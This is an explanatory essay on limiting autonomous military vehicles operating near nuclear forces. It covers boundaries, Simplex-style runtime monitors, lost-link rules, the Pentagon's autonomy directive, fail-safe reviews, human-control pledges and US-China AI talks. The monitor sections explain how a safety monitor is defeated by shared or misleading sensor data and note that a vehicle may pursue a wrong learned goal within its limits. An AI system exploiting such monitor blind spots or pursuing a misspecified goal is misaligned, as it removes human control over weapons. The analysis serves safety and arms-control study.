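The simplest safeguard is to keep a machine away from places where its mistakes would matter most. Engineers can give a vehicle a boundary it must not cross, a time to return and a list of things it may follow or attack. These limits make a failure near nuclear forces less likely. They can also prevent inadvertent escalation, since a commander who has to draw a boundary is more likely to ask which waters the rival considers off limits.

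Many governments consider it necessary to be able to restrict an autonomous weapon's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of use, and to switch it off, according to a 2024 UN report on talks about these weapons, cited by SIPRI. But Russia objects to any discussion of the forms and degrees of human involvement.

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. A target list restricted to Iraqi weapons would have made this mistake less likely, so the incident is evidence for limits on targets.

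A limit on where a vehicle may go works only if the vehicle can determine its position accurately. If an undersea vehicle's position error grows by 1% of the distance travelled since its last reliable fix, then after 600 kilometres it may be 6 kilometres from its estimated position. Its boundary must therefore lie at least 6 kilometres outside the protected waters. Time limits are more robust because a lost vehicle still has a working clock, though it may then take the wrong route home. Boundaries also protect naval bases better than submarines at sea, because the rival keeps its submarines' positions secret.

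### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor can act after a machine has started to go wrong. In Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally steers the vehicle. A monitor checks whether a much simpler backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety, and gives the backup control just before that becomes impossible. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. These parts may be small enough to check mathematically.

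The monitor has to hand over early enough. Suppose a vehicle is closing on a submarine's hull at speed v, the handover takes t seconds, and the backup then slows the vehicle at a rate a. To avoid a collision, it needs a distance of:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 5 metres per second, with a delay of 10 seconds and a slowing rate of 0.05 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 50 + 250, or 300 metres. If the sonar overstates distances by at most 10% in familiar water, the monitor should hand over when the sonar reads 330 metres.

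In the invented collision between state A's undersea vehicle and state B's missile submarine, meltwater bent the sound and made the hull seem further away. Suppose the sonar gave three times the true distance. When it read 330 metres, the hull was 110 metres away, so the vehicle would have hit it even though the monitor worked as designed. The mathematical proof was valid, but it assumed that the measured distance was off by at most 10%.

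This is why a monitor must itself recognise unfamiliar conditions. A simple monitor could measure the water's temperature and salt content and end the pursuit when either falls outside the range in which engineers tested the sonar. That would have prevented this collision, but only if someone had anticipated meltwater. A neural network trained to detect unfamiliar conditions might catch problems that nobody thought of, but it could also be wrong while reporting high confidence.

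A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the main controller gives much less protection than one with its own sensor. Suppose the main controller would cause a collision in 2% of pursuits in unfamiliar water. An independent monitor that misses 5% of dangerous approaches would reduce collisions to 0.1% of pursuits. If the monitor instead shares the controller's sonar, and false sonar readings cause 40% of the dangerous approaches, it would miss all of those and 5% of the rest, or 43% in total. Collisions would then fall only to 0.86% of pursuits.

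The best operational evidence for such monitors comes from American software that pulls fighters out of dives and has saved at least ten pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment. It can rely on the map because terrain doesn't move, and its response, levelling the wings and climbing, is nearly always safe. Researchers have also tried monitors on learned systems. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a design that kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network guiding it.

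An autonomous vehicle near a rival's submarine has no map of the submarine's movements, and if the vehicle turns suddenly, it could look aggressive or hit the ice. Monitoring speed and distance also doesn't prevent errors by a vehicle that has learned the wrong goal, because it can follow the wrong submarine while staying within its movement limits.

### Losing the link

In *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (Arms Control Association, 2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang propose binding rules that would require constant human oversight of autonomous weapons. The rules would also require any weapon that lost radio contact with its controllers to become inactive automatically. This would make it less likely that faulty software attacks a rival's nuclear forces or command system while nobody can intervene.

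Armed forces at war would have strong reasons to refuse a requirement that drones shut down when they lose contact, because an enemy could then disable a whole fleet with jammers. Ukraine and Russia put targeting software in drones largely so that the drones could finish an attack after jamming had cut the link.

The rule would prevent most long underwater missions, since radio works poorly under water and A's vehicle reports only twice a day. A more practical version would send the vehicle home if it received no new order within, say, 12 hours. This would keep a mistake from continuing for weeks, though the vehicle could still make one.

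Engineers also have to decide how a machine should become inactive. A drone that switches off over a bomber base will fall on it. An undersea vehicle that shuts down may sink with the records that could prove an accident. Surfacing is often better because A can recover the records and B can see that the pursuit has ended. In the earlier calculation, surfacing was also much stronger evidence of an accident than a telephone call.

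### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not mean continuous control, which SIPRI says American officials consider nearly impossible between a weapon's launch and its impact.

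The 2023 text addresses unfamiliar conditions more directly than any agreement between states does. The armed services must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

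But the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the American navy could send an unarmed vehicle to follow a missile submarine without any review under these rules, even though the vehicle could ram the submarine. The directive also exempts from the senior review some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Such weapons could return each other's fire before any leader heard of it, although a supervisor must be able to stop them.

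The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is also department policy rather than law, and the board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive requirements not set by law. Congress does require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive. The Pentagon does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons it has rejected or how well the approved ones have performed.

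Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear and related systems for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon by accident, through misunderstanding or without authority. It mainly affects how a state interprets and responds to an incident. For example, B's reviewers might notice that its leaders would have to assess a damaged submarine from a single radio report, and recommend a second source.

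Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), urges every nuclear-armed state to extend fail-safe reviews to AI. She argues that earlier reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can check them adequately, and that both assumptions may no longer hold. She also says that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission.

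A government can carry out such a review alone and keep the results secret, so it doesn't need a rival's agreement or a way to check that the rival is complying. The United States conducted one in 2022. An earlier American review, led by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, ended in 1992, and the government later added coded locks to its missile submarines. This suggests that reviews can lead to changes, but nobody can show that the locks prevented an unauthorised launch.

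A review every few years may also miss changes in software, especially if the Pentagon adopts new commercial models as quickly as Hegseth wants. "Related systems" could include conventional vehicles that operate near a rival's submarines, but Williams concentrates on intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers.

### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised that people will control decisions about nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in wording and form.

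| Date | States | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
| September 2024 | Many states, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nuclear decision-making | Non-binding blueprint from a summit on military AI |
| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation at a meeting between Biden and Xi |

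None of these pledges is legally binding. SIPRI found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, although the commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing people in nuclear decisions is "currently impractical".

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called for people to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

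Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also discuss nuclear risks at their review conferences, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. Before that conference, a group of non-nuclear states called the Stockholm Initiative warned of dangers well beyond launch decisions, saying that design flaws, biased data and interactions between AI systems and regional conflicts could lead to nuclear use. But members decide by consensus at these conferences, and they failed to agree on a final document in 2015 and 2022. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside the treaty, so its members cannot settle the issue for all nuclear-armed states.

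### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which agree on the substance. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue.

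Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The two sides scheduled their next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

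Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader and vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi calls on both countries to always keep AI under human control but does not mention military action. Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

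On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly repeated the 1985 American-Soviet statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no timeline, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

An incident channel would mainly reduce the chance that one side misreads the other's malfunction. This one seems designed for failures of advanced AI models, and a treasury secretary leads the American side of the talks. It could still help after a collision at sea if navies could use it within hours and send evidence along with their assurances. But in the hypothetical case, A did not know about the collision and so could not have reported it.

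### Do launch pledges miss the problem?

Klare and Liang criticise the existing pledges for doing little about autonomous systems near nuclear forces. They describe almost the same accident as the hypothetical collision, in which a mechanical or software fault causes an autonomous system to damage a rival's nuclear delivery system, and during a crisis the rival mistakes the damage for the start of a large conventional attack.

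This criticism holds up well. A could send its vehicle, hit B's submarine and still keep every promise in the table. A would probably also comply with the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it to CNBC, which is that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. Following a submarine may not count as a major operation, and in any case a person ordered it.

The pledges apply only to the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, and even there they may have little effect because few governments seem to want a computer to make that decision. The 2022 wording may be broader, since actions critical to "informing" a decision could include analyzing warning data. It might therefore also help prevent a false warning, but the three governments have not specified which actions they mean.

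Defenders of the narrow approach can reply that rivals are more likely to agree on a limited promise and keep it. Horowitz argues that leaders want to control escalation themselves, so they have their own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. Biden and Xi reached a common position on human control of these launches even though China and the United States disagreed about much else. A wider agreement on autonomous systems would have to define autonomy, which governments have failed to do in years of talks in Geneva.

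A wider agreement would also be harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors once used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows what a neural network will do. A promise about nuclear launches is also hard to check, but governments have less reason to break it.

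Yet narrow pledges can also fail. The United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. According to SIPRI, officials from non-nuclear states feared that the sentence would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. China returned to vaguer language a year after the Biden-Xi meeting. There is little evidence so far that a pledge about launches makes it easier to reach one about drones or undersea vehicles.

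States could instead make narrow promises about how conventional systems behave. For example, A and B could each agree to keep uncrewed vehicles a certain distance from the other's submarine bases. B could use its own sensors to check that A complied, without seeing A's software. The agreement would not protect B's submarines on patrol unless B revealed where they were, but it would cover waters they have to pass through.

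### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would encourage states to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy and to notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed in 1968 after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the 1972 agreement, crews had to signal their manoeuvres and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Each government had to give advance notice of dangerous activities. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints in private.

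Serious incidents became less common after 1972, and in a 1985 article the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success. Relations between the two countries were also improving when it began, so the agreement alone does not explain the decline. Horowitz concludes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly".

The agreement's failures are more useful for judging his proposal. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers in the Mediterranean, despite the ban on simulated attacks. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. The agreement did little about submarines following each other underwater, and it was in force when the *Grayling* hit a Russian missile submarine in 1993.

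Experience with China is also mixed. China and the United States agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft still collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. The incident did not escalate, but it gives both governments a reason to agree on how to handle each other's uncrewed vehicles.

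Uncrewed vehicles could follow some agreed rules more consistently than crews do. Engineers on both sides could write the same rule for giving way into their vehicles' software, much as makers of collision-avoidance equipment for airliners follow a common standard. The rule would have to be hand-coded and override learned behaviour, and each vehicle would still have to recognise the other.

Sharing information could also make states less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. In the invented case, B overestimated the chance of an attack because it judged A's vehicles by their peacetime record. If A had told B in advance that the vehicles were much less reliable near ice, B would have had more reason to suspect an accident.

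But A might not want to reveal where its vehicles fail, because B could use the information to defeat them. B might also suspect A of exaggerating the failure rate to prepare an excuse for an attack. Horowitz accepts that states may refuse to share information that exposes their capabilities or helps a rival improve its own systems. He suggests starting with methods that make systems safer without making them more capable, though he says it is unclear how this would work technically.

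He also expects an agreement to work best in peacetime, which limits its value. In the earlier example with one crisis year in ten, crisis years accounted for more than 99.8% of the total risk. An agreement that halved the risk only in calm years would reduce the total by less than 0.1%. To reduce it much further, the agreement would have to build habits that officers kept in a crisis, such as calling the other navy before sending more ships.
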